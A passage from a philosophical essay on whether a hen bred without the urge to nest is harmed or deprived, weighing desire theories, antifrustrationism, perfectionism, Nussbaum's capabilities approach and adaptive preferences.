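Anyone who traces misery to unfulfilled desire, then, can trace it equally well to aversion in the behavioural sense, but not in the experiential sense, as the train passenger and the simple creature show. It would be more accurate to say that misery comes from getting what one is averse to, though even this need not cause misery, since people may never find out that it has happened.

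Pallies thinks that desire theorists can accept the Buddhist advice to give up desire if it is limited to aversions. Ordinarily they would have to reject the advice, because on their theory a being with no desires cannot benefit from anything. But an aversion can only make a life worse, so they can agree that people would be better off without aversions. This limited advice gives no reason to rid hen C of her attraction to her nest.

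### Antifrustrationism

Heathwood, Pallies and Kelley all assume that satisfying a desire is good. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues instead that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good, a view he calls antifrustrationism. He assumes that how good a world is depends only on what preferences it contains and whether they are satisfied. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

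Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, describes one of Fehige's examples. We paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Fehige asks whether we have done her a favour. If satisfied desires were good in themselves, we would have, since Kate now has one more of them. Most people will think we have done nothing for her. If we had given her the pill and left the tree alone, she would have had an unfulfilled wish, which seems worse than having no wish. So it seems that a new desire can make her worse off but not better off.

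Parfit had given a similar example involving an addictive drug. Someone injects a woman with it, and she then wakes every morning with a strong desire for more, which she can satisfy at once. The drug has no other effect. After ten years she has satisfied more than 3,600 strong desires, but Parfit finds it implausible that the injection benefited her.

Both examples are persuasive, but perhaps because of the kind of desire involved. If the woman finds nothing appealing about the next dose, she has only a behavioural desire for it, like Quinn's man who turns on radios. A theory that counts only experiential desires can agree that she gains nothing. If Kate's wish is more than a disposition, and she is thrilled every time she sees the red tree, it is less obvious that we have done her no favour. Even if she gains nothing, satisfying other desires may still be good.

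Dietz reports an example from Heathwood on the other side. It seems good for a friend if we introduce them to a hobby or a dish they come to love. They had no desire for it before, and afterwards they have one and satisfy it. But people usually enjoy their hobbies, and a hedonist would count that enjoyment as the benefit, so the example does not show that satisfying a desire is good apart from the pleasure.

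The philosopher Peter Singer expressed the antifrustrationist idea while defending preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy as many preferences as possible. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had criticised him for not explaining why it would be wrong to kill someone and create a replacement with as many desires. In a 1980 letter, which Mathison quotes, Singer replied that creating an unsatisfied desire is like "putting a debit in the moral ledger", and that satisfying the desire merely cancels the debit. On this view, utilitarians have no reason to create new beings just to satisfy their desires.

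The ledger also shows why antifrustrationists can care about satisfying existing desires. Once Kate wishes the tree were red, she has a debit, and painting the tree red removes that debit. She is then better off than she was with the wish unfulfilled, but no better off than before she took the pill.

### Scores for the four hens

Suppose the urge to nest has a strength of 10 and the hens are otherwise alike. A symmetrical desire theory adds 10 if the urge is satisfied and subtracts 10 if it is not. The table also includes Kagan's suggestion that an unfulfilled desire is only a missing good.

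| | Hen A: urge, no nest | Hen B: no urge, no nest | Hen C: urge and nest | Hen D: nest, no urge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical desire theory | −10 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Unfulfilled desire as a missing good | 0 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Antifrustrationism | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hen B is 10 better off than hen A on both the symmetrical theory and antifrustrationism. Hen C is 10 better off than hen B on the symmetrical theory, but no better off than hen B on antifrustrationism.

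Hens B and D have the same score on all three views, so being unable to do what one does not want to do makes no difference by itself. This part of the argument about the chicken holds for anyone who accepts any of these views.

Whether a breeder harms a hen by removing her urge is a separate question. Suppose she would otherwise have been hen C. If we combine the counterfactual account of harm with a symmetrical desire theory, the breeder has harmed her by making her 10 worse off, though she has no unfulfilled desire and feels no misery. A desire theorist who thinks that satisfied desires are good and accepts this account of harm must therefore allow that a being can be harmed without wanting anything it lacks. An antifrustrationist need not allow this, because on that view a hen loses nothing by being B instead of C.

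The theories also differ about how to help hen A. A farmer could give her a nest, which would put her in hen C's position. Removing her urge, if that were possible, would put her in hen B's. On the symmetrical theory, the nest is worth 20 to her and the removal only 10. If an unfulfilled desire is only a missing good, the nest is worth 10 and the removal nothing. On antifrustrationism, each is worth 10.

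Pallies's view requires two numbers for each hen's urge, one for how strongly the nest attracts her and one for how averse she is to going without it. If her urge is like his desire about ants, hen A is at −5 and hen C only at +1, so hen B is nearly as well off as hen C. If it is like his desire to be on television, hen A is at −1 and hen C at +5, so removing the urge would spare hen A very little and deprive hen C of a lot. Someone who believes that satisfied desires are good can therefore still think that hen B misses very little, if a nest mainly ends something unpleasant for a hen.

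### An empty life and a full one

Antifrustrationism implies, surprisingly, that a person whose desires are all satisfied over a lifetime is no better off than someone who wants nothing. A woman with a thousand desires, all satisfied, would have a total score of zero, as would the person with no desires. If she also wants a dry day for her birthday picnic and it rains, her total falls below zero, and the person who wants nothing is better off.

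Even the most fortunate people have some unsatisfied desires, so the ledger leaves each of us with a debit and implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer gave up the ledger because he found this conclusion absurd, and Mathison agrees that it is. Fehige accepts the pessimistic implications of his view, and Dietz names the philosopher David Benatar as another who is willing to accept them.

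A defender can reply that this does not make the woman better off dead, because she already has desires about her future that death would leave unfulfilled. But this reply does not cover some people Dietz describes, such as newborn babies, carefree teenagers and heartbroken lovers, who may have no significant desires about their long-term future. Many of them have good lives ahead and would plausibly lose a great deal by dying. If so, part of their loss would be the satisfaction of desires they do not have yet. A hen may be in the same position, since she probably has no desires about next year.

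Another reply is that other things matter in life besides preferences. Fehige assumes that nothing else does, but someone could accept his view of preferences and still think that friendship or knowledge is good for people whether or not they want it. An empty life would then be worse than a full one because it lacks those goods. Gloor's tranquilism leaves room for the same reply. But anyone who makes this reply must give up the claim that where there is no desire there is no harm, because a being could then be worse off for lacking something it never wanted.

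Dietz also finds it plausible that something is seriously lacking in the life of a person who cares about very little. An antifrustrationist may suspect that we are picturing someone listless and unhappy. A cheerful person who wants nothing is hard to imagine, and our reactions to such an unfamiliar case may be unreliable.

Mathison rejects the attempt to avoid the problem by counting the proportion of desires a being satisfies, rather than the total. By that measure, the chicken that wants only to eat, sit, stand, groom and sleep, and does all five, would have a perfect score. Mathison rejects the measure because it implies that someone whose only desire is for Jell-O, and who gets it, is better off than someone who satisfies many important desires but not a few others. It also can't be applied to a being with no desires, since there is nothing to take a proportion of.

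### Removing a desire instead of satisfying it

If a satisfied desire is no better than no desire, a pill that took away Hannah's longing for children would leave her as well off as having a child would. That is hard to accept. She would probably refuse the pill, and people who cared about her would understand why.

Antifrustrationists can explain part of this. Hannah has other desires that involve children, such as wanting to see her parents become grandparents, and the pill would leave those unfulfilled. She may also want to remain someone who cares about having a family. These desires would count against the pill, but a stronger pill could remove them too, and antifrustrationists would then have no reason left to think it had harmed her.

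Hen A presumably has no opinion about which urges she ought to have. If the pill is a poor substitute for a child because of Hannah's wishes about her own desires, the same reason does not apply to the hen. Antifrustrationists can therefore object to changing Hannah's desires without objecting to changing the hen's, and this affects whether breeders should produce animals without certain urges.

Another objection to the pill does not depend on Hannah's other desires. Dietz notes that we usually try to make the world fit our desires, so changing our desires to fit the world can seem like cheating. He discusses Connie Rosati's idea that what is good for someone must suit her as she is. Rosati thinks that if hypnosis or brain surgery leads a person to care about new things, she has been made to fit those things, rather than the other way round. Her point is about acquiring desires, but a similar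 worry applies to a pill that removes one.

### Satisfying desires and creating them

The philosopher Brian Barry thought that desire theorists need not favour creating new desires. In a slogan that Dietz quotes, they could be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". Dietz calls people who accept this slogan "reactive", and people who think that someone benefits from acquiring a new satisfied desire "proactive". Reactive theorists do not think we have helped Kate or the woman with the drug.

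It is hard to be neutral about creating desires without becoming an antifrustrationist. Dietz imagines someone who hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem. The hypnosis may not benefit her, but once she wants the book, giving it to her seems to. A bystander who knows about the coming hypnosis, and cannot prevent it, also seems to benefit her by ordering the book in advance. If both are benefits, her new desire counts, and it is hard to explain why creating and satisfying it was not a benefit as well.

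Antifrustrationism explains this easily, because the hypnosis creates a debit and the book cancels it. Dietz objects first that the view is pessimistic, which the reasons for being reactive do not seem to require. The idea that our desires should guide how we change the world, rather than the reverse, is not gloomy. His second objection is that reactive theorists wanted to avoid treating well-being as a matter of collecting certain states, whether or not the person cares about having them. Antifrustrationists still treat it as a matter of certain states, but as evils to avoid instead of goods to acquire.

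Dietz looks at several ways of leaving out created desires while still counting satisfied ones as good:

- We could ignore desires that have the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis. But then the woman would gain nothing from the book even once she wants it.
- We could count only the desires people actually have, and use them to judge every other life they might have led. Eden Lin objects that someone could then count as well off in a life where none of the desires they had in that life were satisfied.
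- We could ignore future desires. But saving money benefits people who will want it later, even if they do not care about that now.

The proposal Dietz thinks comes closest makes well-being depend on who is judging it and when. If someone's present choice determines whether a desire will exist, satisfying that desire does not count as a benefit from that person's point of view, but it does from everyone else's.

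Applied to the hens, this has the odd result that the correct judgment depends on who makes it and when. Suppose a breeder is deciding whether to produce a bird like hen B or one like hen C. The urge to nest will exist only if he chooses it, so from his point of view satisfying it is no benefit, and hen C is no better off than hen B. A visitor with no say in the matter can correctly judge that hen C is better off. So can the breeder once hen C exists, because her urge no longer depends on what he does. Dietz considers this kind of variation a serious problem, since how well someone's life goes should depend on the facts of that life, not on who is assessing it.

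## The view that a being can be deprived of what it does not want

On a symmetrical desire theory, hen C is better off than hen B because hen C has a satisfied desire that hen B lacks. Other philosophers think that the lack of nesting itself can make hen B's life worse, even if she doesn't want to nest. Their arguments usually begin with people, because most of us are more confident about whether a human life has gone wrong than about whether a hen's has.

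### A grown man with the mind of an infant

Thomas Nagel (1970) argues in *Death* that if death is bad for the person who dies, it is because of what it takes away. One objection is that nothing can be bad for a man unless he minds it. This implies that a man whose friends secretly betray him suffers no misfortune unless he finds out. A defender of the objection might add that betrayal is bad only because people suffer when they learn of it. Nagel thinks it is more natural to say that learning of a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed.

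Nagel's main example is an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, and he is free from care. A full stomach and a dry diaper are enough to make him happy. Most people would call this a severe misfortune, above all for the man himself. Yet apart from his size, he is in the same condition as when he was three months old, and nobody pitied him then. The intelligent adult has disappeared, so it is unclear whom we should pity.

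Nagel answers that we pity the adult. He does not think that contented infants are unfortunate. The misfortune belongs to the man who was intelligent and could still have been, and we can see it only by comparing his condition with his past and with the life he might have led. Nagel infers that much of what is good or bad for a person depends on his history and possibilities, not just on his state at a given moment.

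The claim is that the man has lost his work, his friendships and his plans, and that the same injury keeps him from missing them. His contentment does not refute this, because the claim is not about how he feels. If contentment were enough to show that he was unharmed, a severe injury could harm a man less than a mild one, since a mildly injured man would notice what he had lost.

The example counts strongly against the premise that only misery harms, but less clearly against other theories. A hedonist can say that the man has lost the pleasures of adult life. To rule this out, we would have to imagine a custodian who kept him as cheerful as he would otherwise have been. Many people would pity him even then, though probably fewer. A desire theorist can point to what he wanted before the injury, such as to finish his work or see his children grow up. Hen B has no such earlier desire, because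 she never had the urge to nest.

Nagel also mentions a man who wastes his life cheerfully looking for a way to communicate with asparagus plants. He need not have lost anything he once had, which makes him more like hen B. But he presumably never gets what he wants, so a desire theorist can explain what is wrong with his life too. A man who happily spends his life counting blades of grass, and counts them correctly, would be a closer match to hen B, but opinions about him are more divided.

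### Socrates and the fool

Critics said that a philosophy based on pleasure was fit only for swine. In *Utilitarianism*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that we can find out which of two is better by asking people who have experienced both and can enjoy both. He thought that few such people would agree to become a lower animal in return for all of a beast's pleasures, and that no intelligent person would agree to be a fool, even if persuaded that the fool was better satisfied with his lot. He wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

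Mill accuses his opponents of confusing happiness with contentment. A being with little capacity for enjoyment has the best chance of having that capacity fully satisfied, so its contentment may only reflect how little it can enjoy. This is a good reply to the argument that the chicken with five desires must be doing well because it satisfies all five.

People sometimes read too much into the comparison. Mill believed that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, so his fool lacks a kind of pleasure. He doesn't support the idea that something can be good for a being that gets no enjoyment from it, or give a reason to prefer hen A's life to hen B's. Socrates is dissatisfied because his happiness is imperfect, but he still has his thoughts and conversations, whereas hen A has an urge and gets nothing from it.

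A qualified judge is also hard to find. Socrates has never been a pig and presumably has never been a fool. Mill attributes people's refusal to sink to a lower existence mainly to a sense of dignity, which may not be a reliable guide to which life is more enjoyable. The difficulty is worse with hens. A judge would have to know what it is like to nest with the urge to do so, and what it is like to live in a bare cage without that urge. Neither hen qualifies, since hen C knows only the first and hen B only the second.

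### Hauskeller's tiger

Perfectionists hold that a good life for a being consists in developing and exercising the capacities that belong to its nature. The idea comes from Aristotle, and philosophers who apply it to animals often use his word *telos*, meaning an end or completion. Hauskeller, in *Telos*, explains that for Aristotle each part of an animal exists for the sake of the whole body, which exists for the sake of the activities natural to that animal. A bird has wings, light bones and strong breast muscles so that it can fly. On this view, flying is good for the bird, and being unable to fly is bad for it, whether or not it suffers.

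The philosopher Michael Hauskeller considers a hen, very like hen B, whose drive to nest has been removed by genetic engineering. Bernard Rollin, who ties telos to the needs and interests an animal actually has, would see nothing wrong with this. Hauskeller objects that the rest of the hen's structure would still be for a life she cannot live in a cage. He says of a bird altered so that it no longer wanted to fly, "We would then have killed the bird in it."

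Hauskeller also compares two captive tigers. It is sad to see a tiger in a small cage when he seems to much prefer to roam. Hauskeller thinks it might be even sadder to see one that no longer minds and is content. We are saddened by the mismatch between how the tiger lives and the life his body is for, and that mismatch is just as great when he is content.

Many people share this reaction, but it may have other sources. The word "anymore" suggests a tiger that once minded and has given up, and we may be picturing listlessness, which could itself be a misery. Hen B has not given up anything. An onlooker may also be saddened by something that is no worse for the animal. We might be sadder to hear that a sick friend had stopped hoping to recover than that he still hoped in vain, without being sure which was worse for him.

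Aitken (2008), in *Animal Suffering*, starts from a similar idea about what matters in an animal's life but reaches a different verdict. She defines suffering as experiencing one's life as going badly, and links it to the loss of projects central to that life. For animals, she suggests, these are the survival skills they have evolved. A tiger who cannot hunt has lost such a project, but he is not suffering in her sense unless he experiences his life as going badly. Hauskeller could accept this, since he claims only that there are evils besides suffering, such as death and permanent anaesthesia.

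A biologist may doubt that animals have ends. The philosopher Stephen Clark argued that if species are only groups related by descent, then no single life is proper to chickens, and a battery hen cannot be deprived of it. Hauskeller replies that the argument depends on what an individual chicken's body is for, not on species being fixed. Most individual birds have bodies for flying, however their species began or may change.

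A more serious difficulty is explaining why the life an animal's body is for should be good for the animal. Hauskeller admits that Aristotle had no reason beyond the intuition that it must be, but Hauskeller finds this as plausible as any intuition about the good. There seem to be exceptions. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting lodges in the skin and tears out of her body, and she dies. Her body is well built for stinging, and stinging may protect the hive, but it is hard to believe that it is good for her.

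### Good activities and the equipment for them

Koen Kramer and Meijboom (2021), in *Using Breeding Technologies to Improve Farm Animal Welfare*, want to keep the connection between an animal's body and its good without relying on that intuition. They adapt a dilemma from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. In their version, Hauskeller holds that an activity is good because animals aim at it, while Kramer and Meijboom hold that animals aim at it because it is good.

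They define an animal's telos as the good activities that members of its species typically pursue and have the equipment to do well. The body determines which good activities are open to the animal, but not which activities are good. They can therefore answer the honeybee case by denying that stinging is a good activity. To flourish, an animal must do these activities well. A tiger that hunts but is too clumsy to catch anything is not flourishing, even if someone feeds it. Nor is a rhesus macaque that has learned to imitate human behaviour, since it will probably be bad at both human and macaque activities.

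Kramer and Meijboom conclude that lacking the desire for such an activity is bad. If nesting is good and a hen can do it well, lacking the urge will keep her from it even when she has a nest. The missing urge is bad because of what it prevents, roughly as a broken wing is bad for a bird. In a bare cage it prevents nothing, since the hen could not nest anyway. Kramer and Meijboom accept this, and say that removing an urge an animal cannot act on neither further impairs its life nor improves it.

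Hens A, B and D are equally badly off in this respect, because none of them nests. Kramer and Meijboom also agree with Rollin that an animal with needs it cannot meet is worse off, other things being equal, than one without those needs. Hen A is therefore worse off overall than hen B. But giving hen B a nest box would not benefit her, because she would ignore it, as hen D does. So even on this view, being unable to do what one does not want to do makes no difference by itself.

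The argument also does not show that hen B's condition is bad in the sense of being below neutral. Its premises, that nesting is good and that she goes without it, show only that she is missing a good, as Kagan called it. To show that her condition is below neutral, Kramer and Meijboom would need to argue that the absence of a good activity is bad in itself.

The premise that nesting is good is also open to doubt. Hens probably have the urge to nest because hens that sought out sheltered places in the past raised more chicks. This would explain why they try to nest even if nesting were not good for them. Kramer and Meijboom answer this kind of doubt by suggesting that people may not understand what is good in dust bathing or rooting because they do not know what it is like to be a chicken or a pig. This ignorance is a reason for caution before breeding such activities out of animals, but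 only a weak reason to believe that any particular one of them is good.

They leave open what would make nesting good. It might be an item on an objective list of goods, or it might involve a good experience with a quality of its own. If the experience is what matters, a hedonist can agree that hen B is missing something.

### Nussbaum's capabilities

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reaches a similar conclusion from political theory. She developed the economist Amartya Sen's capabilities approach as a way of judging whether people have real opportunities to live well. In the Los Angeles Times' *Embracing a new philosophy that demands dignity and justice for animals* (2022), she extends it to animals and says it is about meaningful activities and the conditions that let a creature pursue them without damage or blockage.

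Nussbaum (2004), in *Beyond 'Compassion and Humanity'*, criticises Peter Singer's utilitarianism for not counting losses that an animal never notices. Animals raised in bad conditions cannot imagine a better life that they have never known, so they do not notice its absence. A utilitarian can count any pain they feel, but not "the deprivation of valuable life activity that they do not feel". In Nussbaum's view, there is waste and tragedy whenever a creature has an innate capability for something important and good but never gets the chance to use it.

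Nussbaum does not think that everything natural to an animal is good. In her view, a tiger's capability to kill small animals has no value in itself, though a captive tiger may suffer if it cannot exercise its predatory nature. The Bronx Zoo gave its tiger a large ball on a rope, whose weight and resistance were meant to simulate a gazelle's, and the tiger seemed satisfied. In Crooked Timber's *Nussbaum on the Animals* (2006), a blogger asks how we can even begin to tell which of an animal's capacities are good. The tiger example does not help much here, because the zoo was trying to relieve frustration. Hen B is not frustrated, so Nussbaum would need some other reason to count nesting as valuable for the hen.

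Nussbaum thinks that for adult humans, governments should aim at capability, the opportunity to do something, and let people decide whether to use it. By that measure, hen D, who has a nest box, has a capability that hen B lacks. But Nussbaum stops at opportunity out of respect for people's choices, and hen D has not decided against nesting. Where a being's capacity for choice is limited, as a young child's is, Nussbaum thinks we may aim at the activity itself. She says this is usually right for animals too, if we pay close attention to how each species flourishes.

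Her later work applies less well to hen B. The New Atlantis' *Nature, Toothless and Declawed*, a review of her book on justice for animals, quotes her as saying that injustice centrally involves wrongfully thwarting "significant striving". Hen B does not strive to nest, so nobody thwarts her. Nussbaum could reply that hens in general still strive to nest. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Animals*, the strivings she has in mind tend to follow species, but she also wants animals to flourish by their own lights, and by hen B's own lights nothing is missing. Nussbaum could also say that hen B is badly off without being a victim of injustice, which would keep the claim that hen B is deprived and give up only the claim that caging hen B wrongs her.

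### Why nobody pities a hen for not composing music

Hen B does not nest, but she also does not compose music, read novels or suckle her young. If going without something good were enough for deprivation, every animal, even hen C in her nest, would be deprived of almost everything. Following the philosopher James Rachels, Nussbaum notes that it would make no sense to complain that a rabbit is deprived of the right to vote. Anyone who says that hen B is deprived of nesting has to explain how nesting differs from composing music.

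Nussbaum measures deprivation against the norm for the species, after judging which parts of that norm are good. She compares a child who has a mental disability with a chimpanzee whose abilities are similar in some respects. The chimpanzee may be flourishing in its own community, but Nussbaum thinks the child is cut off from forms of human flourishing the child might have had, and cannot flourish as a chimpanzee instead. By the same test, hen B is deprived of nesting, which most hens do, but not of composing music, which no hen does.

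The trouble with the species norm is that it makes an individual's loss depend on what others of its kind are like. If breeders produced only birds like hen B for long enough, her condition would become normal, and by this test she would no longer be deprived, though her life would be the same. Nagel considers a similar idea when he says that blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for a man if all humans were naturally blind. But he then doubts that what is normal matters so much. If we were all bound to die after six months of agony, the inevitability would not make the agony any less unpleasant, and he asks why a deprivation should be different.

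Kramer and Meijboom appeal instead to what an animal is equipped to do. They say that there may be something inherently good in suckling young, but that chickens are not made for it. Hen B, by contrast, has the feet and body to scrape out a hollow and settle in it. But suppose the breeder altered these too, so that she could not make a nest even if she tried. Nesting would then no longer be part of her telos, and the second alteration would have removed the deprivation that the first one caused.

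Kramer and Meijboom would disagree, because they say that removing a body part an animal needs for a good activity leaves its life impoverished. They are presumably comparing that life with the one the animal would have had with the part, so they are no longer relying on equipment alone. Hen B may also lack some of the equipment for nesting. Kramer and Meijboom count cognitive abilities among the things that determine what an animal can do well, and whatever in a hen's brain produces the urge to nest may also guide the movements of building one.

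A third answer is that deprivation depends on what this individual would otherwise have had. Nagel's injured man would have gone on thinking and working if he had not been hurt, so he has lost a great deal. A hen is not deprived of composing music, because she would not have composed any whatever her farmer did. On this view, whether hen B is deprived depends on how she came to lack the urge. If a technician disabled it in the egg, she is deprived, because she would otherwise have grown up with it. If she comes from a line that lost the urge many generations ago, a hen with the urge would probably have been a different bird. Nagel says that Beethoven's childlessness was no misfortune for the children he never had, and likewise a hen that never existed has suffered no misfortune.

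| What limits deprivation | Hen B, if someone disabled the urge in her egg | Hen B, if her line lost it long ago |
|---|---|---|
| The norm for her species | Deprived | Deprived, as long as most hens nest |
| What her body equips her to do | Deprived, if she still has the equipment | Deprived, if she still has the equipment |
| What she would otherwise have had | Deprived | Not deprived |

The last test fits best with the counterfactual account of harm, but it needs a limit on which possibilities count. If there were a drug that let hens enjoy music, every hen whose owner withheld it would be missing something she could have had. Nagel recognises that we have to say how possible something must be before its absence counts as a misfortune, but he does not settle the question.

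### A good that leaves its owner cold

Suppose a farmer lifts hen D into her nest box every morning. She sits on the straw for a while without interest, then climbs out. It is hard to believe that this improves her mornings. Railton's complaint about alienation seems to apply, since nesting does not engage her. Hen B would presumably react the same way, so it may seem odd to say that she is deprived of nesting.

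A perfectionist can reply that sitting on straw is not yet nesting well. When Kramer and Meijboom say that hen B's life lacks something, they are comparing it with a life in which she wants to nest and does so. In that life, nesting would engage her. The objection therefore counts more against the claim that a nest box would help hen B as she is than against the claim that she would have been better off as hen C. Kramer and Meijboom do not make the first claim.

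The objector may insist that hen B's good must suit her as she is now, as Rosati does when she discusses people whose concerns someone has altered by hypnosis. Nagel's injured man shows why this can't be required in every case. His injury took away his interest in books and conversation. If only his present concerns counted, he would have lost nothing except what an infant could miss. The objector could also count his earlier concerns, since books used to interest him. That seems reasonable, but his case then differs from hen B's, because nesting never interested her.

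Another reply is that the animal would enjoy the activity if it tried it. Railton asked only that people would find their good attractive to some degree if they were rational and aware, so a good they do not yet care about could meet his condition. People often enjoy things that did not interest them before they tried them, as when someone takes up swimming at fifty and loves it. Mill would add that the people to ask which of two pleasures is better are those who have experienced both. A hen raised without a nest may also show no interest in one until she has the chance to use it.

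But a hen who would take to a nest if she found one already has an urge that nothing has yet aroused. This is a realistic case, and a farmer should want to know whether his hens are like her, but we have supposed that hen B lacks the urge. Hen D lacks it too, and she has tried the box and ignores it. Perhaps hen B would enjoy nesting if someone gave her the urge and she tried it, but this does not show that she has a hidden liking for it now. In the same way, a mole has no hidden liking for sunsets just because it would enjoy them with better eyes. Nagel makes a related point when he says that life has made us familiar with the goods that death takes away, whereas a mole cannot appreciate vision.

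Appealing to enjoyment also removes the need to claim that nesting is good whether or not a hen likes it. If hen B is missing something because she would have enjoyed nesting, then she is missing the enjoyment. A perfectionist can reject this appeal and say that some goods benefit a being even if it could never care about them. That view is consistent, but few people will believe its implication that the farmer who lifts hen D into her box does her at least a small favour, provided she nests competently.

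### What follows for hens B and C

On the perfectionist view, hen C is better off than hen B because she nests and hen B does not. Hen B may not be miserable, and she may be better off than hen A, but she is deprived. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Nesting is good for a hen, whether or not she wants it.
2. It is within the range of goods that hen B could be deprived of, unlike composing music.
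3. Hen B does not nest.
4. Going without such a good makes a life go worse than it would have gone with it, even if the subject never feels the lack.

We stipulated the third premise when we described hen B. Someone who agrees with Epicurus that good and evil imply awareness could reject the fourth, but would then have to say that the injured man has suffered no misfortune and that a painless death at twenty is not bad for the person who dies. The second premise is easier to reject if hen B comes from a line that lost the urge to nest long ago, because nesting may then be as remote a possibility for her as sight is for a mole. It is harder to reject if someone disabled the urge while she was in the egg.

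The first premise should be rejected. The human examples do not show that nesting is good for a hen whether or not she wants or enjoys it. People who think it is rely on an intuition about bodies or on a presumption that what animals typically do is good for them.

Rejecting this view removes the perfectionist's reason for preferring hen C's life to hen B's. But a symmetrical desire theorist will still rank hen C's life higher, and so will a hedonist who counts pleasure as a good, if hen C enjoys her nest. Anyone who holds that hen B loses nothing at all must reject those two views too.

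## Contented slaves, adapted preferences and freedom

In the online discussion about the chicken, one participant objected that human slaves may also have made the best of their situation. Hardly anyone thinks that a slave's contentment would excuse his master. A perfectionist would explain this by saying that the slave lacks something good for him whether or not he wants it. A more modest explanation is that the master cannot appeal to a contentment that slavery itself produced. On this middle position, whether the lack of a desire excuses a restriction depends on why the desire is missing. A locked swimming pool is no hardship to a man who has never liked swimming. But if he lost interest only because the pool was always locked, his lack of interest is a poor reason to keep it locked.

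Many reports of contented slaves were false. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, describes in his *Narrative* (1845) a slave who met his owner on the road without recognising him. The owner asked the man whether his master treated him well, and he said no. A few weeks later the owner sold him to a trader from Georgia. Douglass gives this as one reason why slaves almost always told people they were content. A slave who says so out of fear still wants what he cannot have, as hen A does. The philosophical problem concerns a slave who really has stopped wanting to be free, or who never wanted it.

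### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (1982) takes its name from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Many utilitarians judge an outcome by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if the grapes are kept from him, because he does not want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he will never have them, so his lack of interest can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences like the fox's "adaptive". Other writers use the term more broadly, for any want or lack of interest that comes from having few options.

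Elster thinks it is very hard to live with wanting many things one cannot get. The fox escapes this tension without deciding to. The change happens "behind my back", as Elster puts it, and something like a drive controls it. A student of Epictetus notices that he is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to want less. Elster expects that people who adapt without noticing will tend to belittle what they cannot have and end up meeker than they need to be, while people who plan the change will try to appreciate what they have. For example, a man in an imperfect marriage might dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he might cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him.

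The chapter *Sour grapes* (2016), from a reissue of Elster's book, opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable, in which the fox is almost dying of hunger. La Fontaine ends by asking whether the fox did better to dismiss the grapes than to complain. If the grapes will stay out of reach whatever he does, perhaps he did, just as hen B is better off than hen A. But someone nearby with a ladder should not conclude from his dismissal of the grapes that he has no use for the ladder.

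Masters benefit when slaves want little. Elster quotes the sociologist Steven Lukes, who suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to get others to have the desires you want them to have, but Elster doubts that rulers can do this on purpose. He thinks subjects become content with little because they would find constant frustration intolerable. They may even invent an ideology that justifies their oppression, but that does not mean they invented the oppression or submitted because they wanted to.

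### When deprived people stop complaining

Amartya Sen wrote about people who have been deprived for so long that they expect nothing else. He argued that a hopeless beggar or a dominated housewife may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of happiness or satisfied desire will make their lives look better than they are. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen did not think the widows were healthier. But the survey recorded only what people said, and a widow may have felt ill without thinking it worth mentioning.

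Nussbaum describes women in a dry region of southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished, because they knew no other way of living. Afterwards they were much more discontented. The fox rejected what he had once wanted, whereas these women had never had clean water. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the fox's kind of rejection is only one form of adaptation.

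If only misery harms, the programme seems to have harmed these women, at least until the water improved. Elster discusses a similar finding from *The American Soldier*, a study of the US armed forces, that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in branches where their chances of it were better. The usual explanation was that frequent promotions gave soldiers excessive hopes. Elster suggests that they may instead have released soldiers from adaptive preferences, so that men who had told themselves promotion was not worth having began to want it. On either explanation, better prospects may increase discontent.

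Nussbaum's example is convincing partly because malnutrition and dirty water make people ill. A hedonist can agree that the women were badly off before the programme, since they were in pain and exhausted, even if they did not trace this to their diet. The example shows that people can fail to recognise what is making them suffer. It is weaker evidence that a lack can harm someone without causing suffering, which a critic of hen B's cage has to show.

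Some people seem to accept bad treatment while still wanting to be treated better. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of what ordinary people think about a woman who endures domestic violence, describes a split among feminist theories. Some hold that women who accept abuse are irrational, lack autonomy or are not acting in line with their identity. Others hold that accepting abuse can be a sound response to the alternatives available. Suppose a woman stays with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless. She wants to stay in the behavioural sense, since she chooses to, but she hates the violence as much as anyone would. Her situation is more like hen A's than hen B's.

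The philosopher Serene Khader revised the idea of an adaptive preference with such women in mind. She points out that many deprived people are taking the best option open to them, and she does not assume that they have lost the ability to choose for themselves. On her account, a person's preference is adaptive in the worrying sense if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, she formed it in circumstances that were bad for her flourishing, and she would probably change it after thinking it over in better circumstances. A woman who loves the songs of her village because she grew up hearing no others meets at most the second of these criteria, so Khader has no reason to worry about her taste in music.

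This account relies less than Elster's on how a want was formed, and more on a view about what is good for people. That is reasonable for food and health, where there is wide agreement. For nesting, it brings back the perfectionist's problem of showing that nesting is good for a hen who has no interest in it.

### Whose contentment is a symptom?

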